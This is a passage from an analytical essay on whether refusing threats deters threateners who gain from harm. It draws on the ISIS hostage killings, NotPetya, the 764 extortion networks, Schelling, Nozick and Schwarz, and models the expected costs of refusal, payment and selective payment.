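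Dietrich also notes that policies with the same deterrent effect can provoke people to different degrees, and recommends the least provoking. This is a reason for targets to refuse politely, since the deterrent comes from withholding payment and an insult adds nothing to it.

### Islamic State's hostages, 2014

Between 2012 and 2015, Islamic State, the jihadist group that then controlled much of Syria and Iraq, held a group of Western hostages for ransom and killed several of them on camera. This is the best-documented case of a threatener that freed some hostages for money but saw more to gain from killing others.

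The U.S. Department of Justice's *ISIS ‘Beatle’ Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Hostage-Taking Scheme* reports that the ISIS scheme involved 26 hostages. According to evidence at the trial of one captor, El Shafee Elsheikh, he and his associates abused the hostages partly to make families and governments pay large ransoms. The captors also wanted political concessions. The department's earlier statement, *ISIS Militants Charged With Deaths Of Americans In Syria*, gives the release of Muslim prisoners as an example.

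The captors demanded 100 million euros ($132.5 million) for the American journalist James Foley, according to WTVR's *James Foley's final months* (2014). GlobalPost, the publication he was working for, never took the figure seriously. Security officials told Ferran and Keneally of ABC News that the group had released several Europeans for a reported $2 million to $3 million each. The demand for Foley was more than 40 times those amounts.

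Ransom payments made a great difference for European hostages. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reports that 14 of the 16 continental Europeans whom Islamic State held in Syria went free. The group murdered three of the four Americans, whose government refused to make concessions, and the fourth died in captivity. The same captors held both groups of hostages, so differences between kidnappers can't explain the contrast. But the United States was also bombing Islamic State, and American deaths would attract more attention, so a payment of $3 million might not have saved the Americans.

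Abou Zeid (2015), in *A Dead Hostage is More Valuable to ISIL*, argues that the value of a hostage's death to the group depended on who the hostage was. In his account, the group sorted captives by nationality, by whether they were soldiers or civilians, and by the likely impact of a publicised killing. It would exchange wealthy local captives for ransom. It kept foreign journalists and other foreigners alive to put pressure on their governments, with public execution as the alternative. It would not release captured Arab soldiers on any terms because it regarded them as traitors. If he is right, the group's gain from harm (g) depended on the target as well as the threatener, and so did whether a ransom could secure a hostage's release.

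Abou Zeid says that ISIL filmed executions mainly to publicise its cause and attract recruits. By September 2014, more than nine in ten Americans had heard of the beheadings, according to New America. The study *ISIL's Execution Videos* examined 62 such films and found that the group aimed its messages at local and global audiences, both friendly and hostile. *Although the (Dis-)Believers Dislike it*, a research note on the hostage videos of late 2014, calls the campaign rationally calculated and contrasts it with the principles of older jihadist leaders such as Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda.

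The group also presented the killings as revenge. The Journal's *Read the chilling email IS militants sent to James Foley's parents* prints the message the captors sent on 12 August 2014, a week before they released the film of his death. In it they complain that the American government had turned down ransoms and prisoner exchanges, then say that Foley will die as a direct result of American bombing. The complaint is doubtful, because the family had heard nothing since the first demand in November 2013. The bombing was real, and if the captors were sincere, the case is an example of the provocation Dietrich describes. They may also have written the email to make a planned killing look justified.

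Two of the captors, Elsheikh and Alexanda Kotey, later gave another account in a 2018 Associated Press interview carried by Newsday. They called the killings a mistake. Kotey saw no benefit in them and thought the hostages would have been more useful as political prisoners. Elsheikh said the killings were retaliation for civilian deaths in coalition attacks. He added that the group shouldn't have threatened to kill the hostages, because it then risked losing credibility if it didn't follow through. Both men expected to face trial, which gave them a reason to distance themselves from the decision.

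The group's attempt to extort money and concessions is well established, and a jury convicted Elsheikh of hostage-taking. The propaganda value is also hard to doubt, given the effort the group put into the films. It is less certain that the group killed for propaganda, since revenge, credibility or some mixture would also fit the evidence. The motive affects what might have helped, because if nobody would ever pay, the group would have no reason to kill for credibility but could still kill for recruits or revenge.

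The policy of refusal was well known before Foley's capture in 2012, but it didn't keep Americans from being taken captive. His captors may not have intended to kill him at that point. According to Abou Zeid, the group took its early captives for ransom, prisoner exchanges and intimidation, and turned to filmed executions as it expanded. A threatener's gain from harm (g) can therefore rise while it is holding a hostage, after the target's policy has failed to deter the kidnapping.

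Punishment partly benefited the Islamic State. Abou Zeid believes that the killings of Foley and another American, Steven Sotloff, contributed to American military intervention, which made the group more attractive to jihadists worldwide.

### NotPetya, 2017

In June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread through computers in Ukraine and then across much of the world. It looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. The Washington Times (2018) reports that infected machines showed a note asking for Bitcoin.

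The security company Kaspersky concluded in *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware*, published on Securelist, that NotPetya's operators couldn't decrypt a victim's disk even if the victim paid. To get a key, a victim would need to send the attackers an installation ID. In similar earlier ransomware, this ID contained the information needed to recover the key, but NotPetya's ID did not.

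Victims of the Petya attack soon had no way to reach the attackers, because Posteo shut down the email account the attackers relied on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Petya Ransomware Campaign May Have Been Neither Of Those Things*. But recovery had been impossible even before that.

By the time the ransom note appeared, a NotPetya victim had already suffered the equivalent of the loss of 100 in the worked case. Paying the ransom of 40 would have raised the total loss to 140. Refusing was clearly right, but it saved only the 40. A reputation for refusing would not have prevented the attack, because the program infected machines whether or not their owners would pay.

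The purpose of the attack seems to have been the harm itself. DW quotes Ukraine's security service as saying that the attackers mainly wanted to destroy important data, disrupt institutions and spread panic. The British government blamed Russia, and its Foreign Office said the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors. The attack disabled computers in about 60 countries and cost organisations hundreds of millions of dollars.

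If this account is correct, the people behind NotPetya wanted to damage Ukraine to gain an advantage in a conflict. They needn't have been spiteful or sadistic, since a state can gain from an enemy's losses without caring about them for their own sake, but the result for victims was the same. The program spread by a fixed design and also hit businesses outside Ukraine, including Russian ones, so its makers may have placed little or no value on much of the damage.

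The technical finding about what the software could do is the firmest part of the case, while the motive is an inference. Incompetent criminals might also write ransomware that can't restore files, but Tom's Hardware points out that the program was sophisticated but its payment system was remarkably poor, which suggests the ransom note was a cover. Britain was highly confident that Russia was responsible, which Russia denied.

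Victims could negotiate payment only with the contact named in the ransom note, while punishment would have had to target the people who chose to release the program. Those people may not have cared how victims replied, so deterring them would have required influencing their decision to launch the attack.

### Online extortion for cruelty or status

Most online extortionists want money. In March 2025, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation warned about networks, including one called 764, whose members coerce children and other vulnerable people for reasons other than money. Members threaten victims, often with exposure, to make them humiliate or injure themselves, then share recordings of these acts with one another.

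In this case the demand is itself a harm, because a victim who complies suffers what the threatener wanted to see. Complying also gives the threatener new material for the next threat. Each act of compliance can increase h, the loss if the threat is carried out, so giving in doesn't make the victim safe and tends to make the next demand harder to refuse.

Refusing withholds the compliance that the threatener most wants, but it may not deter him. He can reach victims and carry out a threat of exposure online, so c and k are both small. If exposing a victim brings him even a little enjoyment or admiration, g can exceed c + k. But carrying out the threat uses up much of his power over that victim, so he has some reason to keep threatening instead.

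Outside help can change the situation more than complying or refusing can. Police can make the threat riskier for the threatener by identifying him, and a platform can remove the audience he is trying to impress. The FBI asks victims and their families to report what is happening, and a victim who has already complied can still report it.

The FBI says that some members want to cause fear and chaos, while others want social status, sexual gratification or a sense of belonging. Members don't demand money, so a financial motive is unlikely, and they share recordings, which suggests that they care about other members' approval. An individual member's motive is harder to determine. Someone who hurts people only to gain rank might stop if the group broke up, but someone who enjoys the suffering could carry on alone.

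## Whether harm that would be done anyway is a threat

Some defenders of logical decision theory deny that undeterred threateners are a problem for refusing threats. They argue that someone who would do the harm even if he expected the target to refuse hasn't made a threat. He has only told the target what he plans to do and named a price for not doing it. A rule against giving in to threats doesn't cover him, so the target is free to pay.

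Schelling (1980) drew much the same distinction in *The Strategy of Conflict*, although he called both kinds of statement threats. A company that says it will cut its price if a competitor does is only reporting its own incentives. A driver who says he will bump any car that doesn't give way is threatening to do something he would have no reason to do, except that the threat might work.

Schelling takes another example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, ruling in the Duke's absence, holds a prisoner whom he means to execute but has no interest in torturing. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo propositions her. She declines, and he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. Torture is useful to Angelo only because he can now threaten the sister with it, whereas a sadist might have tortured the prisoner before she arrived.

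The two versions of the distinction sometimes give different results. Schelling asks whether the threatener would have a reason to carry out the threat once the target has refused, which in the worked case requires g to be greater than c (10). The decision theorists compare carrying out the threat with never having made it, which requires g to be greater than c + k (15). At g = 12, a threatener is reporting his incentives by Schelling's test but making a threat by the decision theorists' test.

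Only the decision theorists define a threat by whether refusal deters it. Their definition makes "never give in to threats" safe advice, but only because it excludes any demand that refusal would not deter. The target still has to decide how to respond to people who demand money and are not deterred by refusal.

### Boulders, rent and bandits

A driver who swerves to avoid a boulder that rolls down a hill naturally isn't giving in to a threat, because just as many boulders would fall if drivers were known to be stubborn. But suppose somebody pushed the boulder to make him leave the road, and wouldn't have pushed it at a driver who was known to keep going. A follower of logical decision theory swerves for the natural boulder but not for the pushed one, even if they are equally heavy.

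Rent is like the natural boulder. A landlord will evict a tenant who stops paying because he wants to let the flat to someone who pays. He would also evict a tenant known never to pay, so a policy of refusing would leave her homeless. Refusal might work if he demanded an extra $500 and would lose money by evicting a good tenant for not paying it.

Bandits are a harder case. A band arrives at a farm and demands half the harvest, threatening otherwise to kill the farmers and take everything. If killing the farmers would be worth the trouble to the bandits, refusal doesn't keep them away, and the farmers do better to hand over half. The loot serves as g here, although the bandits needn't care whether anyone suffers.

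Bandits too weak to bear the losses of a fight have every reason to pretend otherwise. Schelling notes that a threatener can bluff by persuading the target that carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener little, or even benefit him. So the farmers have to judge whether these bandits would attack, and a rule of never giving in to threats doesn't help them do that.

Nozick's essay on coercion has a similar problem with employers. *Coercion: Nozick*, a 2026 lecture handout, sets out four versions of a case in which an employer says the firm will close if its workers vote for a union:

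- The employer would rather stay open, but commits to closing in order to influence the vote. This is a threat.
- The employer doesn't mind either way, and makes the announcement to influence the vote. This is also a threat.
- The employer would truly rather close than deal with a union, and says so only to inform the workers. This is a warning.
- The employer would truly rather close, and says so in order to influence the vote. Whether this is a threat or a warning is disputed.

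An undeterred threatener who would like to be paid resembles the employer in the disputed case, because he announces harm he would do anyway in order to get something. Nozick leans towards calling such announcements warnings. His example is a teacher who would fail a lazy student anyway but tells him so in the hope of making him work. Critics may reply that an announcement made to change someone's behaviour is hard to distinguish from a threat.

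The threatener's motive for doing the harm matters more to a target choosing a policy than his motive for announcing it. If the target is known for refusing, a threatener who would do the harm anyway might see no point in announcing it and attack without warning.

### What logical decision theory recommends

Logical decision theory recommends refusing an ordinary threatener because his decision to approach depends on what he expects the target to do. If a threatener's decision doesn't depend on that expectation, the same reasoning recommends paying him, as long as the payment prevents the harm and costs less than the harm would.

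The table uses the worked case, with a demand of 40 and a threatened loss of 100. It assumes that each threatener knows the target's policy and has no other target.

| Threatener | Result for a known payer | Result for a known refuser | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | −40 | 0 | Refuse |
| g = 30, keeps its word | −40 | −100 | Pay |
| g = 30, breaks its word | −140 | −100 | Refuse |
| g = 130 | −140 | −100 | Refuse |

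Refusing is right in three of these cases, but it prevents the harm only when g = 0. If the threatener will attack whether or not he is paid, refusing only saves the payment of 40.

A target who doesn't know which kind of threatener she faces has to weigh the possibilities. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this in *Open-minded updatelessness* using the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on ("dare"). One driver, Alice, sees what the other does before she chooses, but he can predict her perfectly. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves when he dares, and nothing if she dares when he swerves.

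A normal opponent dares only if he predicts that Alice will swerve, while a "crazy" opponent, as Macé and colleagues call him, dares whatever she does. If Alice's policy is always to dare, she loses nothing against a normal opponent and 10 against a crazy one. If her policy is to swerve when the other driver dares, both kinds will dare and she loses 1 every time. Swerving is therefore better if the chance of a crazy opponent is above one in ten. But it also means giving way to normal drivers, who would have swerved if she always dared.

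A theory about rational agents shouldn't exclude the crazy driver as irrational, because he may simply prefer a crash to giving way, in which case daring is his best choice. Rationality affects how well an agent pursues what it wants, but puts few limits on what it can want. A sadist who finds a victim with little effort, hurts her and escapes has made no mistake in his reasoning. Even if the driver is irrational, a target still needs some way of dealing with threats from irrational people.

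### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates his objection to refusing with a target whose indiscretion would ruin him if it came out. The target can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks the target should obviously pay, because it is too late to avoid being blackmailed.

Schwarz clarifies that the blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, so a refuser can end up in this position. He adds that the target is certain he will never face a similar situation, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers.

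Against an ordinary blackmailer, as in mechanical blackmail, functional decision theory's advice depends on how often she mistakenly approaches someone who would refuse. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if she approaches fewer than one in a million such people. The tiny demand that makes refusal look absurd also makes the theory much less likely to recommend it.

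If the blackmailer is accurate enough, the disagreement remains. The theory then tells someone unlucky enough to receive a letter to accept ruin rather than pay $1. A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that the theory still does better overall, because such situations are less likely than those in which it has the advantage. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish agents often do better on average if they follow it. But he doesn't think this is the right test, and would rather compare the theories across a wide range of decisions, regardless of how each came about.

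Another reply, quoted in the comments, is that the target can't assume he is real. He might be the hypothetical version of himself in the blackmailer's prediction, and whether he pays determines which he is. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He also accepts that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would grant.

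This dispute doesn't arise with a blackmailer who would publish out of hatred but will keep quiet for a price. The target's policy couldn't have stopped her from approaching him. Under both functional and causal decision theory, he should therefore pay if he can afford her price and trust her. Following functional decision theory would ruin him only if he mistook her for an ordinary blackmailer and refused.

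A blackmail letter is some evidence about who sent it. Suppose one potential blackmailer in 100 is undeterred and always writes, while the other 99 write to a known refuser only 0.1% of the time. Then about 91% of the letters a known refuser receives come from undeterred blackmailers. It may seem that he should pay, since he probably couldn't have deterred the sender.

But if he pays for that reason, ordinary blackmailers can predict it and will all write to him. Only 1% of his letters will then come from undeterred blackmailers. The evidence that seemed to justify paying was good only while people expected him to refuse.

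A target can fall into a similar trap if she has never considered that a threatener might be undeterred. Macé and colleagues imagine that Alice starts out believing every driver will swerve if she is stubborn. Then the other driver dares, and she realises he might be crazy. If she is open-minded, she asks which policy she should have chosen at the start, had she thought of this possibility. She swerves if she decides she should have given it a probability above one in ten.

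A normal driver who foresees this will dare in order to put the idea into her head. Alice could protect herself by ignoring ideas that occur to her late, but then she would crash into every crazy driver. Macé and colleagues think it better to be open-minded, even though normal drivers can sometimes exploit it.

Schwarz offers another solution to blackmail, changing what the target wants. If a man would rather ruin himself and his blackmailer than submit, he should refuse by ordinary causal reasoning. In the worked case, refusing a committed threatener leaves the target 60 worse off than paying, so he has to value defiance at more than 60. Schwarz points out that agents with a vengeful streak would also rarely face blackmail, and that evolution may have dealt with the problem this way.

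Pride protects less flexibly than a policy does. A follower of logical decision theory can refuse bluffers and still pay bandits who would attack anyway, but a farmer too proud to submit to anyone will refuse both, and the bandits will kill him.

### Preferences adopted to extract concessions

A taste for revenge can also help a threatener by making his threats credible. Schelling notes that a threatener can pretend to want revenge so badly that he would carry out the threat even if it hurt him, though people who really are vengeful can probably do this most easily.

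If targets give in to threateners who value the harm itself but refuse ordinary ones, an ordinary threatener has a reason to start valuing harm. Defenders of logical decision theory therefore would not give in to a threatener who adopted this preference to extract concessions. For example, they would swerve to avoid a natural boulder, but not to avoid an agent that made itself act like a boulder because it expected others to swerve.

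Suppose an ordinary threatener can rewrite its own values and raise g from 0 to 30. After the change, no reputation for refusing will deter it. But it still uses its old values to decide whether to make the change. By those values, threatening a payer is worth 35, and carrying out a threat against a refuser is worth −15. If it expects the target to refuse even after the change, it does better to keep its old values.

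A refusal policy can therefore deter a threatener from rewriting its own mind, although it can't deter the agent that results. This is a form of mechanical blackmail, with the threatener's mind in place of the program. It has the same drawback: if the threatener has misjudged the target, refusing leads to the harm.

A threatener can also send somebody who enjoys harm instead of changing its own values. Schelling mentions using thugs and sadists to collect extortion money, which makes a threat believable even if their employer would be unwilling to carry it out. He gives a numerical game in which a player who keeps the last move ends up with 1, but gets 3 if he irrevocably hands that move to a third party with different interests and pays for the service.

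When an employer sends a sadist to carry out a threat, the target needs to deter the employer. Suppose the employer spends 5 on finding a target, and the sadist works for the pleasure of it. The employer gains 35 if the target pays and loses 5 if the target refuses, so he has no reason to send anyone to someone he knows will refuse.

Whether this protects the target depends on what the sadist would have done alone. If he values the harm at 30 and could have found the target himself for 5, he would have come without an employer. If finding the target would have cost him 25, he would not have come, because his total cost of 35 would have exceeded the value he places on the harm. In that case, deterring the employer protects the target from both of them.

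Evolution can produce a taste for revenge without anyone choosing it. Suppose vengeful members of a species left more descendants because others yielded to them. Their vengefulness exists because it extracts concessions, just as if someone had designed it for that purpose. But natural selection depended on what earlier targets did, not on a prediction about a target alive today, and a refusal now can't change what those earlier targets did. Someone facing an evolved desire for revenge is therefore in much the same position as the driver facing a natural boulder.

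A follower of logical decision theory might object that the earlier targets reasoned as she does, so the same procedure produced their decisions and hers. If that procedure had recommended refusing, vengefulness would never have been advantageous and might never have evolved. This objection assumes a lot about these ancestors, who probably yielded out of fear.

Schwarz uses a similar connection between generations to argue against functional decision theory. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist. So it tells him to have children and be miserable, although his decision can't affect whether he was born. Refusing an avenger because of what one's ancestors might have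 done seems just as strange.

### Whether the history of a preference should matter

Two threateners may both value harm at 30 today, one by temperament and the other by design. They will behave the same way from now on. Schwarz thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what someone should do in it, so he would treat the two alike. In logical decision theory, the history of a preference can matter, but only as evidence about whether the threat depended on the target's policy.

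Whether someone created a preference in order to extort is a slightly different question from whether a policy of refusal would have prevented it. A gangster might raise his son to be vengeful so that the neighbours will pay him, without considering whether they would. The son's vengefulness is a tool of extortion, but a policy of refusal wouldn't have prevented it. The neighbours gain nothing by refusing him now unless other gangsters consider more carefully what people like them do. A flat rule against yielding to preferences created for extortion therefore depends on the further assumption that the people who create them usually check first whether their targets will yield.

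A preference can also be partly natural. Suppose a man's temperament gives him a g of 12, and he works himself up to 30 because he expects this to get him paid. With his natural g he would have left known refusers alone, so a policy of refusal could have protected them. But if his natural g had been 20, he would have attacked them even without working himself up.

A target will rarely know where a threatener's preferences came from. Threateners who chose their preferences have a reason to say they were born with them, and may be able to destroy the evidence. If a threatener had deleted its earlier version, even a target who could read its source code might learn only how much it values harm, and not how it came to do so.

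The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* discusses a similar problem in trades where one side agrees, for example, to become vegetarian. Audits and reports can help to show whether that person has kept the bargain, but it is harder to know whether he would have become vegetarian anyway. *Counterfactual Trust* is named after the trust this requires. Shoppers seldom need it, because they don't worry that the shop would otherwise have given them the milk for free. In everyday dealings, the problem arises mostly in extortion. If a man hints that he might add a second storey and block his neighbour's view of the sea, she has to work out whether he really wants the extra floor.

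A threatener's past actions are better evidence than what he says. If he has hurt people in secret and without making a demand, he gained neither a concession nor a reputation, so he probably values harm. But this doesn't show how he came to value it, and to learn that, the target would need to know what he was like before he had any prospect of winning concessions.

If the target can't find out about an individual threatener, she can still consider how threateners in general arise. Macé and colleagues suggest that Alice might think about the evolutionary processes that shape her potential opponents, and what mixture of strategies those processes would produce. She could then estimate the probability that an opponent is undeterred, although any particular opponent could be an exception.

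### Whether paying a sadist is trade or extortion

If the neighbour really wants a second storey, paying him not to build it is a trade. But suppose he has no use for the extra floor and would build it only because he enjoys spoiling the view. He too would build it without any hope of payment, yet many people would call his demand extortion.

The argument for calling the sadist's proposal a trade relies on Nozick's baseline, which *Coercive Wage Offers* quotes as the "normal and expected course of events". If a sadist was going to attack anyway, his offer to hold back improves on what the target could expect. Both sides also gain if the sadist will accept something in return for holding back and keeps his word.

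The argument for calling it extortion is that people are entitled not to be attacked, however likely an attack is. Nozick considers a slave whose owner regularly beats him and now proposes not to if he obeys. The proposal improves on what the slave can expect, but it still looks like a threat. One response is that beating a slave is never acceptable, so the beatings can't be the baseline for judging the proposal. The lecture handout rejects this response as unconvincing, uses a morally neutral baseline instead, and calls such proposals immoral offers.

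Another test is whether the threatener would do the same thing to someone who didn't mind. Bandits would take wheat from a farmer who had no use for it, but a sadist has no reason to hurt a person who wouldn't suffer. By this test the sadist is making a threat and the bandits are not, even though refusal deters neither. The test identifies a real difference, because a target who could hide her distress might discourage the sadist but wouldn't stop the bandits.

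The sadist also counts as an extortionist under the test of whether a target would want the proposer to pick her, since any target would rather he picked somebody else. But this doesn't settle whether she should pay. If the sadist keeps his word and has no other target, she does better to pay, but if he can find somebody else to pay him, refusing may lead him to target that person instead.

A target can therefore pay a sadist and still regard the payment as extortion. Calling it extortion may affect whether she owes him money she promised, or whether a court should make him return what she has paid. It doesn't change how much harm the payment prevents.

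### When the target has only a prediction

A target of acausal extortion has only a prediction of what some distant agent would do. She can't look at what that agent did in the past or ask how it got its preferences.

An ordinary threatener needs the target to know about the demand. Schelling points out that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he has no way to communicate with the victim's family or friends. Similarly, in acausal extortion, a target who never works out the demand won't comply, so an ordinary threatener that can predict this has no reason to punish her. A harm-valuing threatener may punish a target whether she refuses the demand or has never thought about it.

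This alone doesn't give her a reason to comply. Complying helps only if the distant agent wants something she can provide, can predict that she will provide it, and would then leave her alone. For any agent she imagines that punishes people for refusing, she can also imagine one that punishes them for complying.

Schwarz similarly suggests that somebody might be set on punishing people who follow functional decision theory. An engineer building an agent for such a world would be wise to give it a different theory. A commenter replies that no decision theory can solve this problem, because the environment could punish an agent for whichever theory it started with. The target of acausal extortion is in a similar position unless she has reason to think that agents who punish refusal are more common than those who punish compliance.

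She also has to consider whether a distant agent adopted its taste for punishment to extort her. If it can predict her well enough for extortion to work, it could probably have predicted before changing its values that she would refuse. Her policy of refusing could then have deterred the change. The policy has no such effect on an agent that valued punishment from the beginning, and she cannot observe which kind of agent she faces.

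The target of acausal extortion, like Alice, may change her mind just because a new possibility occurs to her. Alice at least sees another driver coming towards her, while the target may have only an argument that such an agent could exist, perhaps from somebody who would benefit if she complied. Even if she accepts that distant agents enjoy punishing people, she still needs a reason to think they would stop if she gave them what they wanted.

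## What refusal costs when some threateners are undeterred

A target usually can't tell which threateners are undeterred, so she needs one policy for everyone who might threaten her. The policy that minimizes her losses depends on how many of them would not be deterred by refusal.

### Refusing everyone or paying everyone

In the worked case, the target loses 100 if the threat is carried out and 40 if she pays. Suppose that every potential threatener knows her policy, and that a share q of them are undeterred by refusal but can be paid off, like the one with g = 30, while the rest are ordinary.

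If she refuses everyone, the ordinary threateners stay away and the undeterred ones carry out their threats. She loses an average of 100q per potential threatener. If she pays everyone, they all approach her and each costs her 40. Refusing is therefore cheaper as long as

q < d/h,

which is 40% here. If one potential threatener in ten is undeterred, refusing costs her 10 on average and paying costs her 40. Of that 40, 36 goes to ordinary threateners who would never have approached a refuser.

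Now add a share u whom no payment would stop. They do the same harm to a payer as to a refuser, so their harm cancels out of the comparison. If the target gives them nothing, paying everyone else costs d(1 − u), and refusing is cheaper as long as

q < (d/h)(1 − u).

When u is 20%, the threshold is 32% of all potential threateners. It falls only because there are fewer threateners to pay. The threshold is still 40% of those who can be paid off, so the target only needs to consider what share of them are undeterred. If the unpayable threateners take her money and then do the harm anyway, paying costs her another 40 for each of them, and the threshold rises back to 40% of all potential threateners.

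Some fanatics would kill their hostages whatever anyone offered. These killings make the record of people who refuse to pay ransoms look worse, but they are not a reason to pay, because they would happen anyway.

### How the size of the demand moves the threshold

If the demand is 1 and the harm is 1,000, giving in to everyone loses less than refusing everyone when more than 0.1% of threateners are undeterred. One undeterred threatener in 500, or 0.2%, would exceed that threshold.

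But a threatener who knows that the target will pay has little reason to keep his demand that small. If she can only accept or refuse, he can demand 95, because she would rather pay that than lose 100. Refusing everyone then loses her less on average than paying everyone, unless more than 95% of potential threateners are undeterred. The case for paying small demands therefore holds only if something keeps them small.

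Demands rose quickly in two of the countries Jenkins describes. In Brazil, kidnappers obtained the release of 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in September 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador that December. In Argentina, where companies paid ransoms for their executives, demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

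Haggling can limit how much a threatener asks for. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, apply a kidnapping model by the economist Reinhard Selten to ransomware. The criminal demands D and the victim offers C, which can be lower. The further her offer falls below the demand, the more likely the criminal is to destroy the files in what Selten calls irrational aggression. The chance of this is a(1 − C/D), where a is the chance if she offers nothing. The victim decides what to offer based on her own estimate of a.

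Suppose the files are worth 100 to her, returning them costs the criminal nothing, and the police never catch him. She then pays in full only if he demands at most 100a/(1 + a). If he demands more, she offers less than that limit and he also risks getting nothing, so the limit is his best demand. The limit is 40 if a is two-thirds and 50 if a is 1. In this model d/h never exceeds a half, because the victim can always offer slightly less and accept a slightly higher risk. A criminal who seems more irrational can demand more, so a calm one has a reason to seem irrational.

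### Threats that arrive despite the policy

Suppose 2% of potential threateners are undeterred, and 1% of the rest threaten a known refuser by mistake. Out of 10,000 potential threateners, 200 are undeterred and threaten her, and 98 of the other 9,800 threaten her by mistake. About 67% of the threats she receives therefore come from undeterred threateners.

As with the blackmail letters in the previous section, this is no reason to start paying. Refusing all 10,000 costs her at most 29,800, even if the mistaken threateners also carry out their threats. If she became known for paying, all 10,000 would threaten her, which would cost her 400,000. If refusal works as a policy, most of the people who still threaten her may be ones it could never have deterred.

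Kidnapping statistics have the same bias. Jenkins reports that remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally or emotionally impaired, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans recorded between 1970 and 2016. These kidnappers were unlikely to have understood American policy. They account for 5% of the recorded kidnappings, but their share of all potential kidnappers is unknown because nobody can count the ones who stayed away.

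Death rates among hostages are also hard to interpret. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Loertscher and Milton, who found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western ones. If the American policy of refusal explained the whole difference, concessions would lower the death rate among American hostages from 47% to 12%. Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate is that successful negotiations encouraged 87% more kidnappings. For every 100 Americans kidnapped under refusal, 187 would then be kidnapped under concessions, but deaths would fall from 47 to about 22.

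This calculation probably overstates the benefit of concessions. Jenkins thinks that jihadists' hostility to the United States is a major reason for the killings, so many American hostages might die even if their government paid. If paying reduced the death rate only to 25%, about 47 of the 187 would die, the same as under refusal. The calculation also leaves out anyone the kidnappers later killed with the help of the ransom. On the other hand, Loertscher and Milton found little evidence that jihadists choose victims by nationality. If they don't, refusing to pay gets a country's hostages killed without protecting its other citizens from kidnapping.

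The kidnappers' motives also affect whether hostages are killed. Jihadist groups murdered 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers murdered 6%. Britain's government refuses to pay either kind, but some of the other kidnappers wanted only cash and got it from private parties.

A country that starts refusing after years of paying may suffer more at first, because kidnappers still expect its money. France decided in 2010 to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America found that 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in its database came after a failed raid that year. This isn't a clean test of refusal, because five of the 12 deaths were connected with actual or threatened raids and France went on paying some ransoms.

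### When a mistaken threat still ends in harm

A threatener who wrongly expects a refuser to give in does her little harm if he backs down once he learns of her policy. But a ransomware attacker has usually locked the files before he finds out whether the victim will pay, and he loses nothing by leaving them locked. His mistaken attack therefore does about as much harm as one by an attacker who knew the victim would refuse.

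If a share m of ordinary threateners attack refusers by mistake and always do the full harm, the expected loss from refusing is 100(q + (1 − q)m). With m at 10%, refusing loses less than giving in only if q is below a third. If m is 40% or more, refusing never loses less, even if every threatener is after money.

Britain is about to try a refusal policy under these conditions. The government plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). It says most of the criminal groups attacking the country with ransomware want money, which suggests that q is small. But m may not be small. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the government won't publish a full list of critical infrastructure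 operators, so attackers may not know who is barred from paying. Experts have also questioned whether a targeted ban would change criminals' choice of victims, since many attacks are opportunistic.

Attackers can recognise a school or a hospital, and they may learn over time that such victims don't pay. But Jenkins says that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a while, with little apparent effect, and that such laws might simply drive negotiations underground.

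### Paying only those who would do the harm anyway

If the target could tell threateners apart, she would lose less by refusing the ordinary ones and paying the undeterred ones than by refusing everyone or paying everyone. With q at 10%, she would lose 4, compared with 10 if she refused everyone.

But suppose a share f of ordinary threateners can pass as undeterred. They all approach her and get paid, so the policy costs 40(q + (1 − q)f). At q = 10%, this is 4 + 36f, which is less than 10 only if f is below 1/6.

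| Share undeterred (q) | Refuse everyone | Pay everyone | Pay selectively, f = 5% | Pay selectively, f = 25% | Selective payment is cheaper than refusal if f is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 40 | 2.8 | 10.6 | 3% |
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 5.8 | 13 | 17% |
| 30% | 30 | 40 | 13.4 | 19 | 64% |

When undeterred threateners are rare, the target has to be extremely good at telling them apart from ordinary ones. At q = 2%, mistakenly paying one ordinary threatener in 20 makes selective payment worse than refusing everyone.

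She can also make the opposite mistake of refusing someone who would do the harm. If q = 10% and she fails to identify a fifth of the undeterred threateners, selective payment costs at least 5.2, and f has to be below about 13%.

The share of ordinary threateners who can pass as enjoying harm will probably grow once they know what she is looking for. An ordinary threatener gains 35 from someone who pays him, so he would spend up to 35 on a convincing disguise. Harm done without any demand is good evidence that somebody values harm, but he can fake this by attacking a stranger and demanding nothing. That costs him 15, for one approach and one execution, and is profitable if it convinces several later targets. Paying only people who seem to enjoy harm can therefore cause attacks that refusing everyone would not.

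Jenkins says reports of huge ransoms paid to terrorists inspired criminal gangs, some of which pretended to be terrorists to gain leverage. During the Lebanon hostage crisis of the 1980s, con men who held no hostages claimed to be in direct contact with the kidnappers. Two of them got a down payment from the Church of England.

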